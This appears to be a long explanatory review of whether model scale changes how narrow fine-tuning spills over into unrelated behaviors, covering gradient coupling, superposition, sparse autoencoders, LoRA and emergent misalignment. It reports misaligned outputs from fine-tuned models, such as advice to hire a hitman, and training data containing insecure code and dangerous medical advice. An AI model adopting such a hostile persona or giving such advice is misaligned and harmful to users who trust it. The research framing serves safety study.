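# Does model scale loosen or tighten the coupling between unrelated learned behaviors?

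## What it means for unrelated behaviors to be coupled

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained security holes. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

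Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It is one instance of coupling, in which training one behavior changes another, untrained behavior more than a comparable harmless training run would. It is not yet known whether coupling weakens or strengthens as models get larger. If it weakens, these side effects are mostly a problem for small models, but if it strengthens, safety tests on small models will understate what the same training does to large ones.

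### Weights, gradients and two senses of scale

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behavior depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers arranged mostly in large matrices that stay fixed from one prompt to the next. As text passes through the network, each layer turns it into a new list of numbers, called activations, which differ with every prompt.

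Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct next token little probability. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly takes a small step in the direction opposite the gradient. Pretraining does this on a very large, general collection of text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a much smaller dataset, and narrow fine-tuning draws that dataset from a single task or domain.

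Scale can mean parameter count, so that a "7B" model has seven billion weights, or pretraining compute, the total arithmetic done in pretraining. Compute grows with both parameter count and the amount of text, so if one 7B model saw ten times as much text as another, it used roughly ten times the compute. Parameter count is easier to study because developers often release families of models in several sizes. But the larger models in a family have usually also used more compute, so a trend across sizes does not by itself show whether parameter count or compute is responsible.

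### Why a step on one task moves another

Tasks A and B run on the same weights, θ. Write g<sub>A</sub> and g<sub>B</sub> for the gradients of their losses, and suppose that training takes one step of size η on task A. To first order, the loss on B then changes by

L<sub>B</sub>(θ − η g<sub>A</sub>) − L<sub>B</sub>(θ) ≈ −η (g<sub>A</sub> · g<sub>B</sub>)

The dot is the inner product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. The derivation is a one-line Taylor expansion, given in an appendix to *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020). Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) named the two outcomes in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*. A positive inner product gives transfer, where learning A also improves B, and a negative one gives interference, where learning A undoes B.

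Take a model with only two parameters, a gradient of (2, 1) on task A and a step size of 0.01. The step changes the weights by (−0.02, −0.01). The effect on B depends on B's own gradient:

| Gradient on B | Inner product with (2, 1) | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), aligned | 5 | −0.05 |
| (1, 2), partly aligned | 4 | −0.04 |
| (−1, 2), orthogonal | 0 | 0 |
| (−2, −1), opposed | −5 | +0.05 |

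A falling loss can be undesirable. If B is giving hostile answers, for example, its loss falls when "transfer" from insecure code makes hostile answers more probable.

In a real model, the inner product of two gradients would be exactly zero only by coincidence, so some coupling is the default, though it could be tiny. Two random directions in a space of seven billion dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.00001, so if gradients pointed at random, the coupling would be too small to notice, and noticeable coupling therefore requires gradients that share structure.

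In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for that structure in the insecure-code case. They computed a compressed gradient for each of the 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 matched secure ones, then compared these with the gradients of the fine-tuned model's own harmful answers. Their score is the probability that a random insecure example lies closer to the harmful answers than a random secure one does, so 0.5 is chance. The score rose from 0.552 before fine-tuning to 0.604 after it for a 32B Qwen model from Alibaba, and from 0.431 to 0.865 for a 24B model from Mistral.

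Those last two numbers fit poorly with the simplest version of the account. If the inner product at the starting weights explained everything, the gradients should already be aligned before training, and they mostly aren't. The formula holds for one small step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds and the gradients change along the way, so they may align only as training proceeds. The scores after fine-tuning may also be confounded, because by then the model has trained on the insecure examples and never on the secure ones. The method uses gradients from only the last four blocks of the network, so it could miss a signal elsewhere.

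Reddy and colleagues also ran the test on untuned Qwen models of five sizes. The score rose from 0.507 at 0.5B parameters to 0.590 at 14B, then fell to 0.552 at 32B. All of these scores are close to chance, so they are weak evidence of a scaling trend.

People judge whether behaviors are "unrelated" by topic, which is a poor guide to how similar their gradients are. *GradientSpace* (2025) compares 500 sentence pairs on Meta's Llama 2-7B and reports little correlation between the similarity of two texts and the similarity of their gradients. Subject matter is still the practical rule for researchers to use. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) sorts every test question in its EMERGE benchmark into one of 15 subject categories and discards those in the same category as the fine-tuning data.

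Distance inside the model is more informative. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each test prompt lay from the center of the training data. After fine-tuning, answers to the more distant prompts tended to be less evil, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Relatedness is therefore a matter of degree, and two behaviors that look unrelated to a person can be close together in the model.

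### Collisions and common causes

Incidental coupling arises because a network has a limited number of dimensions in which to represent features. Interpretability researchers usually picture a feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents, as a direction in activation space. A network can hold more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition, but some of the directions then overlap. Suppose the directions for two unrelated features, "missing input check" and "Portuguese recipe", have a cosine similarity of 0.1. Then moving the activations one unit along the first direction also moves them a tenth of a unit along the second.

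Semantic coupling comes from a shared cause. Someone who slips security holes into code for a trusting client is probably unpleasant in other ways, and human writing is full of such characters. A model that has learned this pattern can fit the insecure-code data by becoming more like such a character in all its behavior. The best-known evidence is a "toxic persona" feature described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In the pretraining data, quotations from morally questionable characters activate this feature most strongly, and artificially activating it steers the original model toward misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open-weight models. Steering individual features raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% in previously well-behaved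 models and brought misaligned models back to near their original rates.

Li and colleagues reject the persona reading. When they prompted models to play an evil character, the evil answers showed no trend with distance from the training data, but in fine-tuned models they declined with distance. This is decent evidence against a complete switch of character, but weaker evidence against shared causes in general, because a shared cause could well act more strongly in some contexts than in others.

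The two kinds are also not always clearly distinct. Most theory about overlapping features assumes that the features occur independently. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* argues that the resulting view of overlap, as only interference to be minimized, is incomplete for realistic data. If features that tend to occur together also have overlapping directions, then some of what looks like a collision reflects a real regularity in the text.

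The distinction matters because scale could push the two kinds of coupling in opposite directions. A model with wider layers has more dimensions, so its features can overlap less and incidental coupling should shrink. The same model, especially after more pretraining, may also have a cleaner representation of "the sort of person who would do this". Fine-tuning could then shift many behaviors at once by changing that one representation, so semantic coupling should grow.

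Either half of this hypothesis could be wrong. A bigger model might fill its extra dimensions with extra features and end up just as crowded. It might also distinguish contexts so finely that it learns "write insecure code when someone asks for a file-copying function" without changing its other behavior. Even if both halves are right, total coupling could rise, fall or stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that incidental coupling falls from 0.10 to 0.04 while semantic coupling rises from 0.05 to 0.11. The sum is 0.15 both times, so an experimenter who measured only the sum would report that scale makes no difference.

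The main results do not settle whether scale loosens or tightens coupling. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers more common in more capable models, but capability is less precisely defined than parameter count. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size.

### Measuring the side effect

Fine-tuning can disturb a model even when the data are harmless, so the raw rate of bad answers after training tends to overstate coupling. The standard remedy is to add a matched control, a second fine-tuning run on the same prompts with harmless answers. Betley and colleagues used secure solutions to the same 6,000 coding prompts as their control. The first measure of coupling is the rate of bad answers after the harmful run minus the rate after the control run. If the two rates were 20% and 3%, the coupling would be 17 percentage points. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026)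 applies this paired design to open models from 4B to 671B parameters, with two random seeds for each.

Domingues and colleagues use a different measure, which compares a fine-tuned model with its own starting point and divides by the room that was left for things to get worse:

headroom-normalized shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 0.10 to 0.28 gives a normalized shift of 0.20, because the rate rose by 0.18 out of a possible 0.90. The same rise from 0.60 gives 0.45, because the rate could only rise by 0.40. Zero means no change, 1 means the behavior now appears every time, and a negative value means the model got better. Normalizing allows comparisons between behaviors with very different starting rates, though a large normalized shift can come from a modest raw one. The formula doesn't include a control run, which Domingues and colleagues handle separately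 with prompt-matched controls for twelve of their thirteen datasets.

Both measures leave out how much of the intended task the model learned. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, so the ratio of side effect to task learned was a little under 0.25. This ratio matters when comparing models of different sizes. If a small model wrote insecure code 40% of the time and gave misaligned answers 8% of the time, and the figures for a large model were 80% and 20%, the large model's misalignment rate would be two and a half times as high. But the ratios would be much closer, at 0.20 for the small model and 0.25 for the large one, because most of the difference in misalignment would reflect how much more of the task the large model had learned.

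In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment rose as the loss on the training data fell in most of their runs. They then trained one 32B Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules to see whether any run could fit the data equally well with less misalignment, and found no meaningful example. A model that fits the same data faster will therefore tend to show more misalignment after the same number of steps, regardless of how its size affects coupling.

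Comparing models at equal task learning removes that problem, but the ratio of side effect to task performance at a single checkpoint is a crude way to do it. Betley and colleagues tracked a 32B Qwen model through fine-tuning. The insecure-code and secure-code runs separated on the coding task before step 40, but their misalignment separated only after about step 40, so the ratio changes during a single run. Plotting side effect against task performance for each model size is safer.

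### LoRA and rank

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model, which gets expensive quickly. Many of the experiments on open models use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W0 and learns a small correction to it:

W = W0 + (α/r)BA

If W0 has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. B starts at zero, so fine-tuning starts from the original model.

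For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts all 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA at rank 32 adjusts 32 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 262,144, about 1.6% as many. The rank also limits the correction BA, which can only add a weighted sum of the r columns of B to the output. A rank-1 adapter therefore changes the output along a single direction, by an amount that depends on the prompt.

The restriction can create coupling or remove it. In the two-parameter example, the gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 2) were orthogonal, so training on A did not affect B. If we freeze the second parameter, only the first entries count. Their product is −2, so the same training now damages B. LoRA restricts the update in a more complicated way, but gradients that are orthogonal in the full set of weights likewise need not be orthogonal within the adapter.

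This complicates comparisons across model sizes. For a square matrix of width d, the number of trainable parameters is 2r/d of the number in the full matrix, so rank 32 gives 1.6% at width 4,096 but only 0.8% at width 8,192. Holding the rank fixed therefore tightens the relative constraint as the model grows. The scaling factor can also differ between studies with the same nominal settings. With α = 64 and r = 32, the original formula, α/r, multiplies BA by 2, while the variant used by Domingues and colleagues, α/√r, multiplies it by about 11.3. Even at a fixed model size, changing the rank alone can change a side effect, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* for traits that pass from one model to another through strings of numbers.

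## Feature overlap and feature splitting in wider models

Wider layers loosen incidental coupling only if overlap falls with width and larger models do not fill the extra dimensions with new features. There is decent evidence that overlap falls, at least in the output layer, but much less evidence on how many features larger models add.

### A toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built the small network that most later work starts from. Its input is a list x of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so a high S makes the features sparse, meaning rarely active. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

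h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(W<sup>T</sup>h + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written W<sub>i</sub>, is the direction that represents feature i in the compressed space. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of learned offsets (biases). Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

Now suppose that only feature j is active, with a value of 1. Then h equals W<sub>j</sub>, and the output for some other feature i is

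x′<sub>i</sub> = ReLU(W<sub>i</sub> · W<sub>j</sub> + b<sub>i</sub>)

The output for feature i should be zero because feature i is absent. With a bias of zero, the output is zero if the two directions are at right angles. If their inner product is 0.3, the output is 0.3, so one feature has leaked into another.

The ReLU makes this leakage tolerable. It sets negative leaks to zero, and a negative bias removes small positive ones but also weakens active features. For example, five features can fit in two dimensions as arrows of length 1 pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighboring arrows have an inner product of 0.31, and the other pairs have −0.81. When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the leak into the two distant features, but the two neighbors each receive 0.31. A bias of −0.31 removes those leaks too, but reduces the active feature's output from 1 to 0.69.

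Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks settle into this pentagon when each feature is inactive 90% of the time. At 80% inactivity, the network keeps four features as two pairs of opposite arrows and drops the fifth. With dense features, it keeps only the two most important, at right angles.

Features that share a direction interfere when they are active together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, with two features stored as +1 and −1 in a single dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p. If both are active, they cancel and the network misses both. This happens with probability p², so the expected squared error over the two features is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other gives an expected error of p. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01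 without it. Sharing is therefore much better for rare features, and a network trained to lower its loss will tend to pack many features into shared dimensions.

Widening a network may not give each feature more room. Elhage and colleagues report that in a toy network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of features the network learns, so the number of dimensions per feature stays the same. This holds when there are far more features available than dimensions, which is probably true of language models, but a toy network with interchangeable features is weak evidence about them.

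### Why squared overlap falls as 1/m

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, varied the width m of almost the same toy model while controlling how many features it kept. Under weak superposition, the network represents roughly the m most frequent features, at nearly right angles to each other, and ignores the rest. Under strong superposition, it represents all the features, and their directions overlap.

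Widening a network affects coupling differently under weak and strong superposition. A weakly superposed network gains new features as it widens, but its features already overlapped little. A strongly superposed network spreads the same directions over more dimensions, so each pair can overlap less. With 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, Liu and colleagues found that reconstruction loss under strong superposition fell roughly in inverse proportion to width. The fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three quite different patterns of feature frequency. Under weak superposition, the loss followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did.

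The 1/m comes from a fact about arrows. Take n arrows of length 1 in m dimensions, with n larger than m. However one arranges them, the largest overlap between any two obeys

max |w<sub>i</sub> · w<sub>j</sub>| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

This follows from the n × n matrix of all the inner products, which has n ones on its diagonal. The matrix has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, and they add up to n. The sum of its squared entries equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues. That sum is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, which gives m(n/m)² = n²/m. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n(n − m)/m for the n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries. The mean squared overlap is therefore at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), and the largest squared overlap cannot be smaller than the mean. When n is much larger than m, this lower bound is close to 1/m.

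The table below gives the formula's results for 50,000 features, roughly the vocabulary size of an older language model, and then for a number of features that grows with width.

| Features, n | Width, m | Lowest possible mean squared overlap | Its square root | Squared overlap with all other features, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1,024 | 0.00096 | 0.031 | 47.8 |
| 50,000 | 8,192 | 0.00010 | 0.010 | 5.1 |
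| 400,000 | 8,192 | 0.00012 | 0.011 | 47.8 |

If the number of features stays fixed, making the model eight times wider reduces the squared overlap between features by a factor of about nine, and the overlap by a factor of about three. Moving the activations one unit along a feature then changes a typical unrelated feature by about 0.010, down from 0.031.

If the number of features also grows eightfold, a typical pair still overlaps by only 0.011, but each feature has eight times as many others to overlap with, so the summed squared overlap returns to 47.8. The coupling between two particular unrelated behaviors should therefore fall with width in either case, while the total disturbance across all the model's behaviors might not fall at all. An experiment that tests one side effect could lead to a different conclusion about the same pair of models than one that tests thousands.

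The formula gives the minimum overlap, and a network's features could overlap more. But random directions in m dimensions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so a network wouldn't need a special arrangement to get close to the minimum. In the toy networks of Liu and colleagues, the overlap of the frequent features closely matched it.

In a layer of width m, only about m²/2 features could be arranged at nearly right angles to each other. The remaining features, which were the rare ones, overlapped more. Some had mean squared overlaps near 1, which hardly fell as the network got wider. For a layer of width 4,096, m²/2 is about 8.4 million, and it is unclear whether a language model of that width has more features than this. If it does, the features for unusual behavior, which matter a good deal for safety, are the most likely to overlap heavily.

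Width also grows much more slowly than parameter count. In the model families that Liu and colleagues examined, parameter count grew roughly as width to the power of 2.5. A model with ten times the parameters is therefore only about 2.5 times as wide, which would reduce squared overlap to about 40% of its former value and overlap itself to about 63%.

### The test on real language models

Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four families of open models: OPT (125M to 66B parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5B to 72B), Pythia (70M to 12B), and GPT-2 (all four sizes). They treated each token in the vocabulary as one feature. The last matrix in a language model has one row per token, and the model scores a token by taking the inner product of its row with the final activations. These rows correspond to the arrows, so the researchers computed the overlap between every pair of rows.

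The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, but the data were too noisy for Liu and colleagues to fit a line and measure an exponent. They did measure how the models' prediction loss falls with width, and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 after allowing a separate constant for each combination of model family and test dataset. They derived a similar value, 0.88 ± 0.06, from published figures for DeepMind's Chinchilla models. Both are close to the 1 that the overlap theory predicts.

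The loss exponent is only indirect evidence about overlap. Wider models in these families are usually deeper too, and the theory requires that the loss due to limited depth shrink at a similar rate. Liu and colleagues argue that it does but do not measure it. Loss can also fall as 1/m for other reasons, such as a wider network averaging over more noisy copies of the same computation, though Liu and colleagues think this averaging applies mainly to models with capacity to spare. The measurement of the overlaps is therefore stronger evidence about coupling than the measurement of the loss, even though it is less precise.

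A bigger problem is that the analysis covers the output layer but not the intermediate layers, as Shi and colleagues point out. The number of features in the output layer is the vocabulary size, which is about the same for every model in a family, so extra width can only reduce overlap there. A hidden layer has no such limit on its features, and a wider one could represent distinctions that a narrower one ignores. The 1/m law is therefore most likely to hold in the output layer, and results from that layer cannot show whether larger models use their extra width to represent more features.

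The law may also be of little use for the very largest models. Liu and colleagues note that between about 70B and 700B parameters, developers seem to have scaled models mostly by adding layers. If width barely changes, the floor on overlap also stays about the same.

Under this law, related features can stay close together as models get wider. For example, "I like" can continue with "cats" or "dogs", and training pulls the directions for those two tokens together so that a single activation can make both likely. Liu and colleagues treat this pull as a small constant that depends on the data and not on the width. The mean overlap across more than a billion pairs of tokens can therefore fall as 1/m while "cats" and "dogs" stay just as close. Shi and colleagues describe the same effect in toy models, where features that often occur together can have aligned directions because each helps to reconstruct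 the other.

### Overlap inside the network

The evidence for hidden layers comes from much smaller networks. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) separated width from parameter count, which was not possible in the language-model comparison. They split each neuron in a hidden layer into several and divided its connections among them, so the network had more neurons but no more nonzero weights.

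The clearest example is a logical formula made of eight clauses, each with its own four variables. The formula is true if all four variables in any one clause are true. A network with eight neurons got 78.7% of test cases right. With 16 neurons and the same number of nonzero weights, accuracy rose to 88.7% when the researchers divided the connections at random and to 99.4% when they kept each clause's variables together. Measured overlap between features also fell. The gains were generally largest when there were many clauses and few neurons, though they leveled off beyond about 16 clauses for eight neurons.

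This is good evidence that more neurons can reduce collisions even without more parameters, but the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to language models. In the analysis by Kong and colleagues, doubling the number of neurons cuts the expected number of collisions between four-variable clauses by a factor of about 128 (2<sup>7</sup>). That is far steeper than 1/m, but it depends on sparse connections, because two clauses collide only if all eight of their variables feed the same neuron. In an ordinary dense layer, every input feeds every neuron. The experiments covered logical formulas and image classifiers, but not transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

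A wider network does not necessarily use its extra dimensions to separate features. Shi and colleagues review experiments on networks that had enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Some neurons still responded to several features, because the random starting weights happened to put those features together and training never separated them.

### Splitting and absorption

To see whether a larger language model has more features, or better separated ones, researchers first have to find the features. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that they train on the language model's activations. Given an activation vector x, it computes

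f = σ(W<sub>enc</sub>x + b<sub>enc</sub>)

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub>f + b<sub>dec</sub>

Here σ is a function such as the ReLU, f is a list of numbers called latents, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Each latent has a direction, which is a column of W<sub>dec</sub>. These directions form the dictionary, and there are usually many more of them than the layer has dimensions. Training pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct x accurately while using few latents at a time. Researchers label a latent by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, and hope that it corresponds to a single feature of the language model.

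The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on the size of its dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of feature splitting, in which a small dictionary has one latent that responds to punctuation marks. A larger dictionary may have separate latents for periods, commas and question marks, and none for punctuation in general.

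Splitting comes from enlarging the sparse autoencoder while the language model's weights and activations stay the same, so it isn't evidence that concepts, and therefore behaviors, become more separate as language models scale. The concepts also still overlap geometrically after the split. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so the direction of the comma latent still includes whatever the language model uses to represent punctuation, and moving the activations along it would affect punctuation in general as well.

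A related problem is absorption, in which a general latent fails to respond to some of the examples it should cover. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on a small model that had learned from children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In the dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", because a separate latent responded to that name instead. Someone who looked only at the larger dictionary might conclude that the model does not treat Lily as a female name.

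The training objective favors this because it lowers the sparsity penalty without worsening the reconstruction. In an example based on a construction that Shi and colleagues present, 30% of tokens are female words, including "Lily", which makes up 10% of all tokens. If each concept has its own latent, and both activate at strength 1, the total activation averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 per token. If the "female" direction is instead added to the direction of the Lily latent, and the general latent does not activate on "Lily", the average falls to 0.3 with the same reconstruction and no change to the language model.

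Absorption happens in real models too. Shi and colleagues found that a latent in Google's Gemma-2-2B for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", and a latent specific to that word carried the first-letter information instead. Across a larger set of dictionaries, mean absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose with dictionary size. These tests cover only first-letter spelling and depend on hand-set thresholds, so the rate for other concepts could be quite different.

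It is hard to say how much of the splitting reflects real structure in the model. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts, while the rest cover old concepts more sparsely. But the sparsity objective can favor splitting even when the data has no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which the data came from exactly two clusters in 100 dimensions, and a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents still scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary with two.

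Absorption also depends on how the dictionary is trained. Bussmann and colleagues trained nested dictionaries, in which the first few latents must reconstruct the activations on their own before the later ones add detail. This kept general latents alongside specific ones and reduced absorption, but made reconstruction slightly worse. A property that goes away when researchers change only the dictionary is poor evidence about the model.

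### When the studied model grows

Varying the size of the dictionary does not measure how many features a language model has per dimension, as Shi and colleagues stress. The experimenter chooses the number of latents, while the number of features in the model is unknown. Testing whether scale changes coupling requires varying the size of the language model instead. A useful comparison would train autoencoders in the same way, at comparable depths, on several sizes from one model family, and check whether the recovered directions for unrelated concepts overlap less in the larger models. Even then, feature splitting could distort the counts.

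Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, provide some evidence on how feature overlap changes with model size. They compared autoencoder representations of concepts such as months, weekdays and chemical elements in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. The representations were more spread out in the larger models and changed less under noise. As the researchers added noise to the activations, the average distance between representations grew 145-fold for Pythia-70M, 16% for GPT-2 Small and 5% for Gemma-2-2B.

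Size is only one of many possible explanations for this trend, because the three models come from different families, with different training data and a different autoencoder for each. Another measure in the same study doesn't follow the trend. When Sun and colleagues grouped the encoded representations into clusters and added up the distances needed to connect them, GPT-2 Small's were more spread out than Gemma-2-2B's for weekdays and chemical elements, despite GPT-2 Small being far smaller. The measurements also concern the spread within a group of related concepts, whereas incidental coupling depends on the overlap between unrelated ones.

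### Features with more than one dimension

Some features seem to need more than one direction. The months of the year form a ring in the activations of several models, with December next to January, and a ring needs at least two dimensions. Researchers call such a feature a feature manifold. Each latent in a sparse autoencoder has only one direction, so the autoencoder has to cover the ring with many latents, each responding to a small stretch. On this view, much of what looks like splitting is the autoencoder approximating one manifold piece by piece.

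Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, put a number on the cost. Suppose that a feature occupies d dimensions and its activations have length t. The autoencoder may use at most k latents at a time, with k smaller than d, and must reconstruct every activation to within an error ε. Provided that the feature's values fill out some region of those dimensions, the number of latents it needs is at least

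C(t/ε)<sup>(d−k)/k</sup>

where C is a constant that does not depend on ε. For a ring with one active latent (d = 2, k = 1) the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles this minimum. For a five-dimensional feature with one active latent the exponent is 4, and halving the error multiplies the minimum by 16. If the autoencoder may use d latents at once, d directions are enough. But Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that a common form of the sparsity penalty still favors adding extra directions in that case.

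Their alternative gives each unit a small subspace instead of a single direction. In the eighth layer of Mistral-7B, they found 77 latents that respond to the names of months in an ordinary autoencoder and 8 such groups in theirs. The 12 latents that contributed most to the representation of months carried 28% of the activity across all 77, while the top two groups carried 67% of the activity across all 8. The months formed a complete ring, in calendar order, inside a single group. Moving the activations around this ring in the original model changed its predictions about the calendar.

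Large dictionaries could be very inefficient if many features are manifolds. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modeled how an autoencoder should divide its latents among features to get the lowest loss. If each additional latent keeps improving the fit to a common manifold, the autoencoder can get a lower loss by adding latents to that manifold and never representing rarer features. In one simulation with a single such manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

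Michaud and colleagues produced this behavior with points on a circle, where the loss kept falling as they added dozens of latents. When they also varied the points' distance from the center, extra latents soon stopped helping. They don't know which case is closer to real activations, so it is unresolved whether real autoencoders behave this way. Multi-dimensional features can't fully explain splitting and absorption, because the "Lily" calculation above works with features that have one direction each.

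The months in the ring might be twelve features after all. Shi and colleagues mention a toy model in which compressing twelve separate but correlated features produces a similar circle.

This dispute matters less for coupling than it seems to. Neighboring months on an evenly spaced ring are 30 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.87. That angle is the same whether the layer has 1,024 dimensions or 8,192, because the ring uses only two of them. If training changes how a model treats January, there is no geometric reason to expect a smaller effect on February in a wider model.

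Shi and colleagues report that researchers found circles for days and months in both GPT-2 Small, with about 0.1B parameters, and Mistral-7B. The smaller model had clean circles even though it could answer only 8 of 49 test questions about days. This one well-studied case offers a little evidence that related concepts stay close together as models grow.

### What geometry predicts for fine-tuning

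To get from overlapping directions to coupling, go back to the inner product of the gradients for tasks A and B. For one weight matrix and one token, the gradient is the outer product of the activation a that enters the matrix and the error signal e that training sends back to it. The inner product of two such gradients then splits into two factors:

g<sub>A</sub> · g<sub>B</sub> = (a<sub>A</sub> · a<sub>B</sub>)(e<sub>A</sub> · e<sub>B</sub>)

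Suppose all four vectors have length 1 and overlap only by chance. With m = 1,024 dimensions, each factor is typically about 0.03, so the product is about 0.001. With 8,192 dimensions, each is about 0.01 and the product is about 0.0001. Incidental coupling through a single matrix should therefore shrink roughly as 1/m. If fine-tuning moves the activations a fixed distance along one feature, there is only one factor, and the coupling shrinks more slowly, as 1/√m.

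This argument depends heavily on the assumption that overlap is due to chance. But two chatbot replies share a language, a format and a polite tone even if one is about Python and the other about marriage, so their activations have these features in common at any width. Subtracting a matched control run removes much of the effect of these shared features. The remaining leakage comes from the features that differ between the harmful and harmless data, and should shrink with width.

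Small leaks may also have no effect on behavior. In the toy model, the ReLU and a negative bias zero out anything below a threshold. Something similar could happen in a language model, so that leaks have no effect until many of them add up. Elhage and colleagues made them add up deliberately, using perturbations no more than a tenth of the average size of the input that pushed on many overlapping features at once. The toy network's vulnerability to these perturbations rose more than threefold as superposition formed. Fine-tuning does not search for such combinations, but it could still produce some by chance over hundreds of steps.

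About half of all chance overlaps between features are negative, so if these overlaps caused the side effects, training on insecure code should make some unrelated bad behaviors more likely and others less likely. Which behaviors moved in which direction would depend on accidents of pretraining, so a second model with different starting weights should show different side effects. Instead, GPT-4o and other models moved in the same harmful direction. Leakage between randomly overlapping features is a poor explanation for such a consistent shift, so most of the effect would probably remain even if extra width removed all such leakage.

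The angles between features also don't show how much a model uses a direction once training has pushed the model along it. For example, a persona direction could be at right angles to the features for recipes, marriage and Python. If later layers use that direction in every reply, a small push along it would still change the answers on all three subjects.

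## How narrow fine-tuning produces broad misalignment

The leading explanation of emergent misalignment involves a direction in the model's activations that represents a type of character and affects replies on every subject. In this account, fine-tuning on bad answers in one domain strengthens the direction, which also brings out the character's other traits. Good causal evidence supports this in a few models, but researchers still disagree about how general it is and how much the measured rates of misalignment depend on the data format and the scoring.

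### The insecure-code experiment

In the insecure-code data, each answer consists only of code, with no comment or warning. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the answer copies the file and then lets everyone on the system change it. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 such examples, then sampled its answers to eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Under the usual rule, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

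Some answers were extreme. When a user complained about their husband, the model suggested hiring a hitman. The 20% misalignment rate is an average over the eight selected questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6% on a wider set of 48 questions. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, reached about 50% after the same kind of fine-tuning.

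The secure-code control shows that fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause broad misalignment. In another control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. This did not produce similar misalignment. A third control was a "jailbroken" model, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It complied with them but was not broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code model still refused most explicit requests for harm. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the important factor is the intent implied by the training answers.

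### Cleaner data and smaller models

Insecure code is an awkward dataset for studying side effects because models fine-tuned on it often answer ordinary questions with code, which judges don't count as misaligned. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) therefore built three datasets of bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. In one medical example, a parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed a cleaning product, and the answer recommends vinegar if the product was bleach.

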